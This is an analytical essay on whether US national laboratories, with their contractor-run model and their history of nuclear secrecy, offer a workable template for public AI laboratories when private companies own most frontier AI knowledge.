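# Private ownership of AI expertise and the limits of the national laboratory analogy

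## What national laboratories do for the state, and why they are proposed as a model for AI

A national laboratory is a permanent research institution that a government owns or sponsors. In the United States the term usually means the 17 laboratories of the Department of Energy, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The oldest began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Some still design and maintain nuclear weapons, and others run particle accelerators or supercomputers, or do energy research.

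Several American researchers and policy groups now want the government to set up similar laboratories for artificial intelligence. The model appeals to them because the national laboratories gave the state its own experts in a dangerous technology. But the government owned nearly all the knowledge about nuclear weapons, and it had a legal category, Restricted Data, that could cover such knowledge whoever produced it. Private companies own the knowledge behind the most capable AI systems, along with most of the computers and data. Whether a public laboratory can do the same job under those conditions depends first on what the national laboratories do for the state.

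### A public owner and a private employer

Most people who work at a national laboratory are employed by a contractor rather than the government. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. The arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), and 16 of the 17 laboratories use it. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the council of the laboratories' directors lists as government-operated (NLDC, 2021). Contractors can be universities, non-profits or companies. Princeton runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, the non-profit Battelle runs Pacific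 Northwest, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia.

The legal form is a management and operating contract. According to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, officials set the research objectives and control security, safety and spending, while the contractor runs daily operations. Congress carried this wartime form into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The contractor's fee averages less than 3.5 per cent of operating costs, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

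Sixteen of the laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, a wider legal class of which the department counts 39 across the government. GOCO status determines who owns the buildings, while FFRDC status determines what the operator owes its sponsor and gets in return. The terms are in the government's purchasing code, under *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An agency may sponsor a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. In return it gets access that ordinary contractors do not have, including to suppliers' proprietary data, but the government does not intend it to use that access to compete with private firms. Sponsoring agreements run for five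 years at most, but agencies can renew them. Stanford's contract for its accelerator laboratory, for example, dates from 1962.

The main reason to have contractors run the laboratories is staffing. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017) reports a belief, as common now as in the 1940s, that government rules make it hard to recruit and keep scientists. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees.

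### Four services

A good laboratory serves the state by building what others cannot or will not build, evaluating what others have built, advising officials, and preserving knowledge after the people who first had it retire.

The most visible work national laboratories do for the state is building things. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge developed the atomic bomb, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, has landed several rovers on Mars. The Department of Energy says its laboratories do research that does not suit universities or companies because of its scope or the equipment or number of disciplines it requires.

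Judging matters just as much to an agency that buys or regulates. When a company tells an official that its product is safe, the official needs someone who can check the claim and has no financial stake in the result. The rules on access and independence make an FFRDC a candidate for that role. AI has little independent checking of this kind so far. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, states that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or order from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, since the American and British governments test some models, but the claim is right in general.

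Sandia National Laboratories describes its scientists as "honest brokers" who can give advice freely because a contractor employs them and shields them from political pressure. Sandia is describing itself, and it has a budget to defend. Still, officials will struggle to find other experts who neither sell the product nor work for the politician asking the question.

The laboratories' role in preserving knowledge gets less attention than it deserves. Much of what a weapons designer knows is tacit, learned through practice and impossible to write down fully, so it is lost if the team breaks up. The purchasing code encourages long relationships partly because continuity attracts good staff. Sandia kept operating as its management passed from a subsidiary of Western Electric, the telephone equipment maker, to a Lockheed Martin company in 1993 and a Honeywell subsidiary in 2017. The Department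 of Energy considers the ability to replace a manager without breaking up the institution one of the contract's main attractions.

### Proposals to copy the laboratory

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines these models partly by the reason governments care about them, which is that they could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces through long computation on specialised chips, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

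Companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025, as cited by Klosowski (2026) in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that the scarcest resource for any oversight body will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, because that expertise has increasingly consolidated in the private sector.

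The most detailed plan for a laboratory is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. It proposes that the Department of Commerce sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL), to measure what models can do, develop the methods behind technical standards, look for security weaknesses and advise on export controls. NAIL would not build frontier models. The federation estimates that training one from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the computing power for experiments on models trained by others costs a few million a year.

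The federation proposes a full laboratory and a smaller version called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, or TACK. TACK would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could not cover everything Commerce has to do, but it could start sooner and show whether the idea works. The federation gives no budget for the full laboratory but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year.

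The federation argues that Commerce should have the new centre running within two years. That leaves little slack, because recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months from first announcement, which the federation concedes is a long time in AI. Commerce's existing FFRDC, for cybersecurity, went from a first notice in April 2013 to a signed contract in September 2014. The sponsor has to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement office has to review the plan.

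Its case for the FFRDC form is mostly about pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A contractor can exceed the cap, but its budget limits by how much. The Software Engineering Institute, for example, has $130 million for 700 people, or roughly $186,000 each, and that money must also cover computers and offices. A laboratory on that budget would have to hire far fewer people or attract them with something other than money. The federation proposal relies on the second option, citing senior researchers who have left industry for universities to gain the freedom to publish.

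The purchasing code requires a sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. The federation points to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (then called CAISI), as the source of that expertise. But the federation also argues in the same document that the department cannot recruit and keep the experts it needs, so the department must already have some of the expertise it wants the laboratory to supply. This difficulty can be overcome, because checking research takes fewer people than doing it. A more serious difficulty is that nothing in the plan obliges a company to hand over a model. NAIL would work closely with industry and perhaps broker a consensus on how to evaluate new models. It could study any model whose weights are public, but for other models it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was examining.

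A more modest proposal would use existing centres. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu discusses Executive Order 14409, which set up classified government testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside technical expert can catch an error. Liu therefore proposes that the Department of Defense appoint FFRDCs such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

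Liu accepts that another layer of checking takes time. The argument for financial independence is sound but incomplete, because an assessor with no stake in the outcome can still miss what only the developer knows.

### The case for a public alternative, and a reply from the industry

Sitaraman and Pascal ask for much more in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator published in September 2024. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. They use "public AI" to mean that the government should provide, own and operate parts of this stack alongside the private ones, and should regulate the private industry as it has long regulated railways and telephone companies.

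Sitaraman and Pascal worry most about the government depending on a few firms, which exposes it to whatever those firms, or the individuals who control them, decide to do. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. Public employees with expertise could build systems for which there is no market and judge whether a contractor's offer is any good. If an AI system ever proved catastrophically dangerous, Sitaraman and Pascal would rather that public servants in a classified facility encountered it first, since the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets.

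Proponents of a national laboratory for AI find existing programmes too reliant on the dominant AI companies. The National AI Research Resource, then a pilot scheme, gave researchers access to computing power and data, but much of what it offered came from those companies. The scheme has since grown, and Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports a new operations centre to widen access. However, a government does not learn how to train or inspect a frontier model by giving researchers access to computers.

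In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, goes through the Vanderbilt paper line by line and objects to nearly all of it. He considers staffing the biggest obstacle. A larger budget will not attract leading experts, he argues, unless the government also offers a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and the people it trains will leave once they learn their market value. Lockwood also disputes the claim that reliance on contractors has weakened the state's own capacity, because the Department of Energy built the nearest thing to a national AI infrastructure through contractors and partnerships with technology firms. He expects frontier models to stay proprietary unless the government prevents it, so he thinks safety research needs the companies' cooperation and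 a parallel public effort to train such models is "not tractable, full stop".

Lockwood responds to the claim that government has a fine record with dangerous technologies by saying that the private sector is not allowed to compete in these fields, so "nobody else is on the track". If that is right, the nuclear record shows how well the state performs when it has a monopoly, but offers little evidence of how it would perform with competitors.

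Lockwood's critique is much stronger against the government building AI itself than against the government judging what contractors build. Lockwood's only objection to in-house experts who could assess contractors is that the government will not be able to hire and keep them, which is the problem that the FFRDC form was meant to ease. Lockwood also does not discuss the risk that a partner will withdraw from a partnership built on trust.

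### The view from Los Alamos

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are on the staff of the original weapons laboratory, argue for closer partnerships with AI companies rather than for doing the work themselves. They write that neither the laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment has an effort large enough to avoid strategic surprise, whereas for most of the past 80 years the United States was often first to a breakthrough. To give a sense of scale, they mention a $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing. They blame a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement for the government's inability to use the best models in much of its defence work.

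Losing the lead matters so much to the laboratories because of how they assess threats. For decades, American scientists could estimate what a rival might invent from what they could do themselves, because everyone worked from the same science and under the same limits of talent and time. But AI agents may find approaches that no person has considered. No theory predicts what 100,000 of them could achieve on a supercomputer, so the only way to find out is to run them.

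The three therefore propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility at the laboratories where agents would search for new weapons and weaknesses. It would also give officials some warning after a powerful model is created and before it spreads. The agents would run on frontier reasoning models, which private companies currently make, so a public laboratory would be using private technology to produce its warnings.

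The laboratories would gain from such a facility, and Los Alamos offices paid for the paper, so its argument deserves some skepticism. But its admission that the laboratories have fallen behind is more credible because it comes from inside them.

Pruet had described the dilemma more personally some months earlier, as director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, in an interview with Dickman (2025), *Q&A with Jason Pruet*. Pruet recalled that after the war the Atomic Energy Commission paid for giant machines that no university could afford, such as the Stanford accelerator, and so let outsiders work at the frontier of physics. Pruet traced this pact to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who laid the groundwork for permanent federal support of science. In AI, companies own the giant machines. The laboratory's Venado computer has 2,500 graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, compared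 with perhaps 50 or 100 at a typical university, and Pruet still thought the laboratory was behind. Because industry is so far ahead, Pruet called partnership with it "the only possible path". Pruet also wanted to preserve Bush's pact, but did not claim to know how to do both.

This advice has been put into practice. OpenAI agreed to lend its models to the national laboratories for scientific and security research (GZERO Media, *OpenAI strikes a scientific partnership with US National Labs*). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in the Department of Energy's $5 billion Genesis Mission, which applies AI to fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). These arrangements make the laboratories users of AI, but they do not give the state an independent judgement of the models, which the federation wants NAIL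 to provide.

### What a nuclear analogy can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and sorted them under four headings: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. National laboratories are not among the headings, and writers on AI have taken much more interest in treaties and inspectors than in the institutions that gave the state its experts.

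Critics can fault the analogy on several grounds. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium and changes faster, and governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Several of the reviewed works also note that private industry dominates AI, while the state took early control of nuclear technology.

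Hatz replies that most of these works do not depend on the two cases matching. Some borrow nuclear concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how competition over AI differs. Others revive bold ideas, such as the 1946 American plan to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and so widen the range of policies that people will discuss. Many draw warnings from nuclear history. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a popular model for AI, but most studies that examine it conclude that nobody should simply copy it, because inspectors who count nuclear material would have trouble with software. Hatz considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

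That seems correct, but we learn something from a difference only once we know what it changes. Hatz's review lists private control as one difference among others, and we can't tell from the list whether such control would ruin a public laboratory, merely make one more expensive, or matter for only some of its services.

### The argument under test

The worry about ownership can be set out in three steps.

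1. The laboratories served the state well because the state owned the knowledge.
2. The state does not own frontier AI knowledge.
3. So a laboratory built on the same plan would not serve the state in the same way.

The opening premise is a causal claim, and there are other plausible explanations. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* calls the contract model an important reason for the laboratories' lasting vitality, but money or the urgency of the war could explain it equally well. A laboratory that served its sponsor well in a field where private firms held most of the expertise would be strong evidence against the premise. So would evidence that the state never owned nuclear knowledge as completely as is usually claimed. The department's account of the 1946 Act suggests this may be so, since it says the Act allowed management contracts in order to gain the benefit of American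 industry's "skill and experience".

The premise about AI looks safer, since the models and the experts are at private companies. It would fail if the state had, or could get, most of what matters. Researchers publish a good deal, some developers release their weights, and Lockwood points out that much of the software for training models is open to anyone, including the government. The state can also hire people, buy access or compel disclosure. If what the companies keep to themselves is a small part of the whole, or goes out of date within months, their ownership of it would matter less than it seems to.

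The conclusion could be wrong even if both premises are right, because the four services do not all require ownership. A laboratory would need nearly everything the companies have to build a frontier model, but it might need only skilled people and enough access to judge one. The FFRDC rules already give a centre access to suppliers' proprietary data without making the state its owner, although they would not cover a developer that sells nothing to the government. Advice depends on sound judgement, and a laboratory can preserve only knowledge it has acquired. If a public body reliably found faults in privately owned systems, using access the owners could not withdraw, that would show that the conclusion holds for building models but not for judging them.

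## How the state came to own nuclear weapons knowledge, and how complete its ownership was

The claim that the American state owned its nuclear knowledge can mean four things. A state can hold legal title, for instance by taking the patent on an invention. It can control the materials and plants that the knowledge is of little use without. It can employ the people who know how to do the work. It can forbid everyone else to use or publish what they know, even if they worked it out for themselves.

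A state can have one of these without the others. For example, a company that loses a patent still has its engineers, and a physicist who is forbidden to publish still knows the physics. During the Second World War nobody needed to distinguish them, because the army paid for the plants and the scientists and kept even the existence of the Manhattan Project secret. Barely twenty officials had formal access to information from all parts of the project, according to Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this control to write into law.

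### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have let basic science circulate freely and allowed a new civilian commission to restrict only the related technical information. Then, in January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The Secretary of War also warned senators that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover military information that private people discovered for themselves. The committee gave up trying to separate science from technique and changed the title of the bill's section on information from "dissemination" to "control".

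The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* was strictest about physical things. It made the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the only lawful owner of any plant that could produce enough fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also gave the commission title to all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private researcher had made lawfully and at private expense. The researcher received compensation and might get permission to keep the material, but could not own it. The Act made it a crime to make an atomic weapon without the commission's authority. Private people could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was mined.

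Ideas were harder to take over, and Congress dealt with them partly by abolishing private title. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful solely for making fissionable material or for using it in weapons. The Act revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report new discoveries in the field within 60 days unless they had applied for a patent. Patents on civilian uses survived, but the commission could make their owners license them for a reasonable royalty. The Act also had the president transfer to the commission all the processes, drawings and technical information that the government already owned. The state thus held ordinary title to the weapons work it had paid for, but mainly just prevented anyone else from holding title to the rest.

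The Act also gave the government power to forbid disclosure. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use for power, except data the commission decided people could safely publish. Unlike other government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so later writers called it "born classified". Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

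Congress did not say whether the definition covered data that private citizens produced without government help. The Attorney General told the commission in 1947 that Congress had probably meant to include such data. But he admitted the point was open to doubt and suggested adding words such as "whatever the source of origin". The commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

Government secrecy over nuclear technology has not been complete, although Scienceline (2015) gives the usual summary that the government has forced complete secrecy on both public and private work ever since the Manhattan Project. By August 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission had lifted secrecy from all of its own research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. The commission spent much of the 1960s trying to establish that it had any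 power to impose secrecy on private work.

### The people who knew how

The state directly employed few of the people who made the bomb, because contractors ran the production plants as well as the laboratories. DuPont built and ran the wartime reactors that produced plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Part of the expertise was in private hands from the start. The army went to DuPont, for example, because the company already knew how to build and run large chemical plants.

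The state had a contract with each contractor, and the 1946 Act set many of the terms of production contracts. Contractors worked in plants that the commission owned and could not subcontract without permission. They had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and obey the commission's security rules. They could not give employees access to Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated them and the commission had approved them. According to the House committee's report, later contracts gave the United States title to inventions that contractors made in the course of the work. Under these terms, the government got nearly everything that the contractors' staff wrote down.

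But much of a weapons designer's skill is tacit, and no contract could make people hand it over. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. A designer needs judgement to tell which small departures from a component's drawing will ruin the weapon, and the drawing can't supply it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction to ask where new nuclear states find their workforce. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the two sociologists conclude that the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons, because the practical skills needed to build them can be lost.

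The history of other countries' bombs gives some support to the view that building one requires tacit knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which still took until 1949 to test a copy. Britain had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the delay. France, China and India later tested bombs too. American law could punish spies, but it did not bind foreign scientists who worked out how to build a bomb themselves. The United States did not, in any strong sense, own knowledge that five other governments also acquired.

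The tacit knowledge in weapons design gave the state some practical control over designers at home. They could practise their skill only where there was plutonium, which no one could legally hold without the commission's authority. Those who stayed in weapons work therefore stayed in the laboratories, whoever employed them. But designers could also leave weapons work and take their skill into a related field. In 1963 the AEC's classification staff noticed that companies were developing commercial devices that would also help someone make fissionable material or weapons. Many of the engineers developing them had worked on secret projects for the commission.

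### What Congress opened to industry in 1954

By 1953 companies were pressing for access to nuclear technology, above all to reactors for generating electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed them to own reactors under licence, although the state kept title to the fuel until 1964. Companies could also see certain categories of Restricted Data if they agreed to the commission's security rules. Weapons, naval reactors and gaseous diffusion, then the main method of enriching uranium, remained closed to them. The Act also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in weapons, so an inventor could now patent a way of enriching uranium or producing plutonium, which the 1946 Act had ruled out.

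The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, and the Act again did not mention private research. This did no harm for a few years because companies worked mostly on power reactors. Hewlett observes that trade secrets in that field lost their value quickly and that a leak would not have endangered the country.

The gas centrifuge was a more serious matter. It spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope used in bombs, and the AEC feared that it would make enrichment possible in small, cheap plants that were easy to hide. In 1960 several American companies asked to work on it. The commission could not refuse outright, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and a ban would have handicapped American industry. So it offered the companies access to its own centrifuge data under the usual security rules.

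The AEC's staff had already noticed that, under this arrangement, a company that wanted none of the commission's data had no reason to accept its rules. The AEC therefore amended its regulation in April 1961 to cover private centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". By 1964 the AEC's own contractors were far ahead of the private firms, and the staff proposed to deny the firms government data while still controlling whatever they discovered on their own.

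This needed a new regulation, Part 26, on what the drafts eventually called "Private Restricted Data". The staff considered banning private people from passing on or receiving centrifuge data at all, but dropped the idea because it would have raised too obviously the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. Then a Justice Department lawyer, Wayne Barrett, went through the 1954 Act section by section and concluded that it probably did not give the commission the power it wanted. He read several sections as applying only to people who had a contract or licence with the commission. The commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" and relied mostly on history in his reply, saying that Congress in 1946 had been determined to protect the secret of the bomb.

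The Justice Department eventually accepted a version without criminal penalties, but others still objected. The New York City Bar Association called the commission's reading of the statute "fragile support" for such a large limit on private rights, and also thought the rule was unconstitutional. In January 1969 the commissioners reviewed another draft, were still unconvinced, and sent the legal questions out for more study. Part 26 never took effect. When a case involving a private company arose in autumn 1969, 23 years after Congress created Restricted Data, the commission still had not agreed on a rule for applying the category to private companies.

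### KMS Fusion

KMS Industries, a research company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, founded by Keeve M. Siegel, wanted to generate power by using a laser to produce nuclear fusion. In this method, an intense laser pulse heats the surface of a tiny pellet containing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The surface material flies outward, and the recoil drives the rest of the pellet inward, making the fuel so dense and hot that its atoms fuse and release energy. Hydrogen bombs also compress fusion fuel, but they use X-rays from a fission explosion. Anyone who understood the pellet well was therefore getting close to one of the most sensitive secrets in the weapons programme.

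The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records his account. The AEC sent him to a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, where researchers from several countries discussed heating fusion fuel with lasers. He then got an AEC grant to study the subject and ran a simple computer model of a laser striking a sphere of fuel. The simulated sphere imploded and gave off a burst of neutrons, the sign of fusion. He had not been looking for an implosion and knew of nobody who had published the idea. He could not take the work to the university because it was classified, but KMS, which already employed him as a consultant, was interested.

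The private firm therefore did not think of this entirely by itself. Brueckner had been a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953, soon after the first hydrogen bomb test, and knew how the bomb compressed its fuel. He agreed in the interview that this must have influenced his designs. A second public agency, the Defense Atomic Support Agency, also had a part. The catalogue entry for the American Institute of Physics' *Documents relating to the KMS Fusion Project, Inc., 1971-1984* lists one of its contracts, on the laser heating of deuterium, in the project's early history. James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused Brueckner of stealing the laboratories' ideas. Ray Kidder of Livermore told Wellerstein that Livermore had been working on laser fusion since about 1960. Brueckner said he had not known this at the time and was still not sure it was true.

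The subject was already secret, regardless of who thought of it first. *Lasers and Laser Applications*, an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) classification bulletin from April 1969, required work on compressing hot fusion fuel by inertia, as the pellet does, to be treated as secret. When the company consulted the AEC later that year, the commission's security staff told Brueckner the work was classified and had to stop. Siegel and Brueckner took their case to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let the company go ahead.

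Seaborg's officials still needed some legal hold on the company. Part 26 was no longer an option, so the commission returned to the no-cost contract, a device from the 1950s, and KMS had one by early 1971. The government paid nothing, and the company financed its own research and accepted the commission's classification and security rules in return for permission to continue. The contract also solved Barrett's problem. The 1954 Act required a contractor to promise in writing to keep Restricted Data from any employee without a security clearance, and this requirement clearly applied once a company had signed. According to Wellerstein, Brueckner's papers also say that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen and that nobody could have worked on military lasers before, though Brueckner did not remember these limits.

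The AEC negotiated with KMS even though its lawyers had disliked such contracts when they considered them in 1967 as a general substitute for Part 26. The lawyers called it "very unorthodox" to govern private people through negotiated agreements, since a government normally gives orders.

In public the commission claimed much more. McCool (1970), in *Laser Classification Panel*, circulated a draft letter to outside scientists whom the AEC was asking for advice on laser secrecy. The letter warned that researchers outside the programme were following some of the same paths as the weapons designers, and said that the rules on Restricted Data bound every American citizen, even those without a government sponsor. Six months later the commission's director of classification was less sure. McCool (1971), in a second paper titled *Laser Classification Panel*, passed the commissioners a memo in which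 the director predicted that strict secrecy over civilian laser research would cause "a very difficult administrative and political problem" if it went on for long. There had been no crisis so far. KMS seemed content with its contract. Moshe Lubin, who led similar work at the University of Rochester, had said that the rules held back some of his research, but he was not making a fuss. Gulf Energy and Environmental Systems, which had considered entering the field, had decided not to spend its own money and expected to ask the commission for funding instead.

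The two weapons laboratories and the Defense Department warned against relaxing the rules, though Livermore's director, Michael May, a University of California employee, wondered whether releasing much of the technology might serve the country better than keeping it secret. The outside panel recommended declassifying the subject gradually, and Marshall (1971), in *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel*, told the commissioners that this could work.

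The arrangement still favored the government over the company. In September 1972 John Nuckolls and Lowell Wood of Livermore, with two colleagues, published a paper in *Nature* on compressing matter with lasers. Brueckner had no advance notice and was upset to read things he had not been free to publish himself. He had applied for a patent in July 1970, and that October the government imposed a secrecy order on the application that lasted almost four years. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, took Brueckner's side, and in 1980 an appeals court ruled that an invention with a peaceful use is not "useful solely" in a weapon. Brueckner got the patent in 1981 but never made money from it, because KMS owned the rights.

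In May 1974 KMS announced that its laser had produced neutrons from fusion. A group from Livermore came to inspect the work and, by Brueckner's account, was amazed at how good the implosion was. About 40 scientists, funded by Siegel and an oil company, had achieved this before far larger public laboratories.

But the company was nowhere near building a reactor. It had calculated that a laser pulse of about a kilojoule would ignite the fuel, but ignition turned out to need roughly a thousand times more energy. Brueckner left that year, when it was clear that the theory was missing something important. Siegel died in 1975 while testifying to Congress. KMS then became a government contractor. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser Fusion Program* (1978), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that KMS had met the terms of its contracts for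 1976 and 1977 and had made several unique contributions to the manufacture of fuel pellets.

Brueckner thought in hindsight that the AEC had been strict but fair, and had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that the relationship seems less friendly in letters from the time. In the KMS case, the state brought private expertise under its rules without owning it or paying for it. The commission could do so because the company needed its permission and because both sides preferred a deal to a lawsuit. The commission also had people at Livermore and Los Alamos who understood the physics at least as well as the company did, so the government did not have to rely on the company's word when KMS announced that it had produced neutrons.

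Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Department of Energy, told Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that some of KMS's technology had been classified. According to the same article, the government also classified two privately developed methods of enriching uranium with lasers. In 1972 the AEC published a notice instructing anyone who had demonstrated a new method of separating isotopes to report it, so that officials could tell them what was secret.

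### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government finally asked a court to enforce the rule against people who had signed nothing. Howard Morland, a reporter with little scientific training, had used public sources and conversations with government scientists to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued under the 1954 Act to stop the magazine from printing it. Government lawyers argued that the article was Restricted Data even if some of it was Morland's original work. They did not argue that he had stolen secrets or seen secret papers.

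Judge Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, granted an injunction in March. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill it had taken to pick out the important parts of the public material and put them together. He held that the statute was neither too vague nor too broad, but he did not rule directly on whether a private person's own ideas could be born secret.

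The injunction lasted until September. Chuck Hansen, an amateur historian of nuclear weapons, wrote an 18-page letter to members of Congress arguing that anyone could deduce Morland's concepts from published work. The department classified the letter, and the Justice Department went to court to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed it in full. With little left to protect, the government dropped its case, so no higher court ruled on the question.

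The department told Congress the next year that the law had worked well. It said it had won in court and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had let the information out. Representative Paul McCloskey doubted this, and asked whether the real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. The department's deputy general counsel replied that this "may very well be true". Officials also conceded that possessing Restricted Data was not in itself a crime, and that they could not require private citizens to submit their writing for review. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

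The case is weaker evidence about new private discoveries than its fame suggests because, as Secrecy News points out, the government's own scientists had worked out and classified everything in dispute long before Morland wrote about it. KMS was closer to an example of a company that knew something new, and the state had avoided going to court over it.

### How much the state owned

Physical control was the most complete of the four, and probably the most important. Every leak in this history was of information. Morland's readers learned roughly how a hydrogen bomb works, but none of them could build one, because they had no plutonium and no lawful way to get enough of it. Without that barrier, the state would have had to rely far more on its secrecy rules, which were too weak for that.

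The state had strong legal title to the work it had paid for, which was nearly all of it. The House committee's figures give a rough measure of the state's share. In 1979 the Department of Energy renewed secrecy orders on 1,117 patent applications. Of these, 924 covered inventions that the department or its predecessors had generated, 117 had come from foreign governments, and only 76, or about 7 per cent, covered privately owned inventions. The count leaves out anything nobody tried to patent, and secrecy may have discouraged private inventors from entering the field. Still, little secret nuclear technology seems to have begun outside the government's programme.

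The state had less control in law than in practice over the people who worked on nuclear weapons. They were employed by contractors and could resign, and some of them took what they knew to private companies. But the government paid for their work, decided who could see secret data, and was the only lawful customer for a bomb.

The power to forbid disclosure was much weaker in practice than it appears in the statute. It did not apply abroad. At home it worked well on people who had signed contracts or wanted something from the commission, but poorly on a determined newspaper. Fear of prosecution may also have kept many people quiet, though that effect is impossible to measure.

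The laboratories' staff were the best-informed people in the field because the government had paid for nearly all the research for three decades and controlled the materials that others would have needed to catch up. The patent rules and the secrecy law did not give them that lead. The premise that the laboratories served the state well because the state owned the knowledge therefore needs changing.

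## What AI companies hold, what the state holds, and what is open to everyone

The second premise of the argument about ownership is that the state does not own frontier AI knowledge. That knowledge has several parts, as the state's hold on nuclear weapons did. A company that builds frontier models has computing power, the weights of its models, training data, written methods, staff with tacit knowledge of large training runs, records of how people use its products, and models it has not yet released. An intruder could copy some of these within hours and a government could buy others, but a few are very hard to get either way.

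### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorted known AI supercomputers worldwide by owner. Companies had less than 40 per cent of the combined performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The actual shift may have been larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

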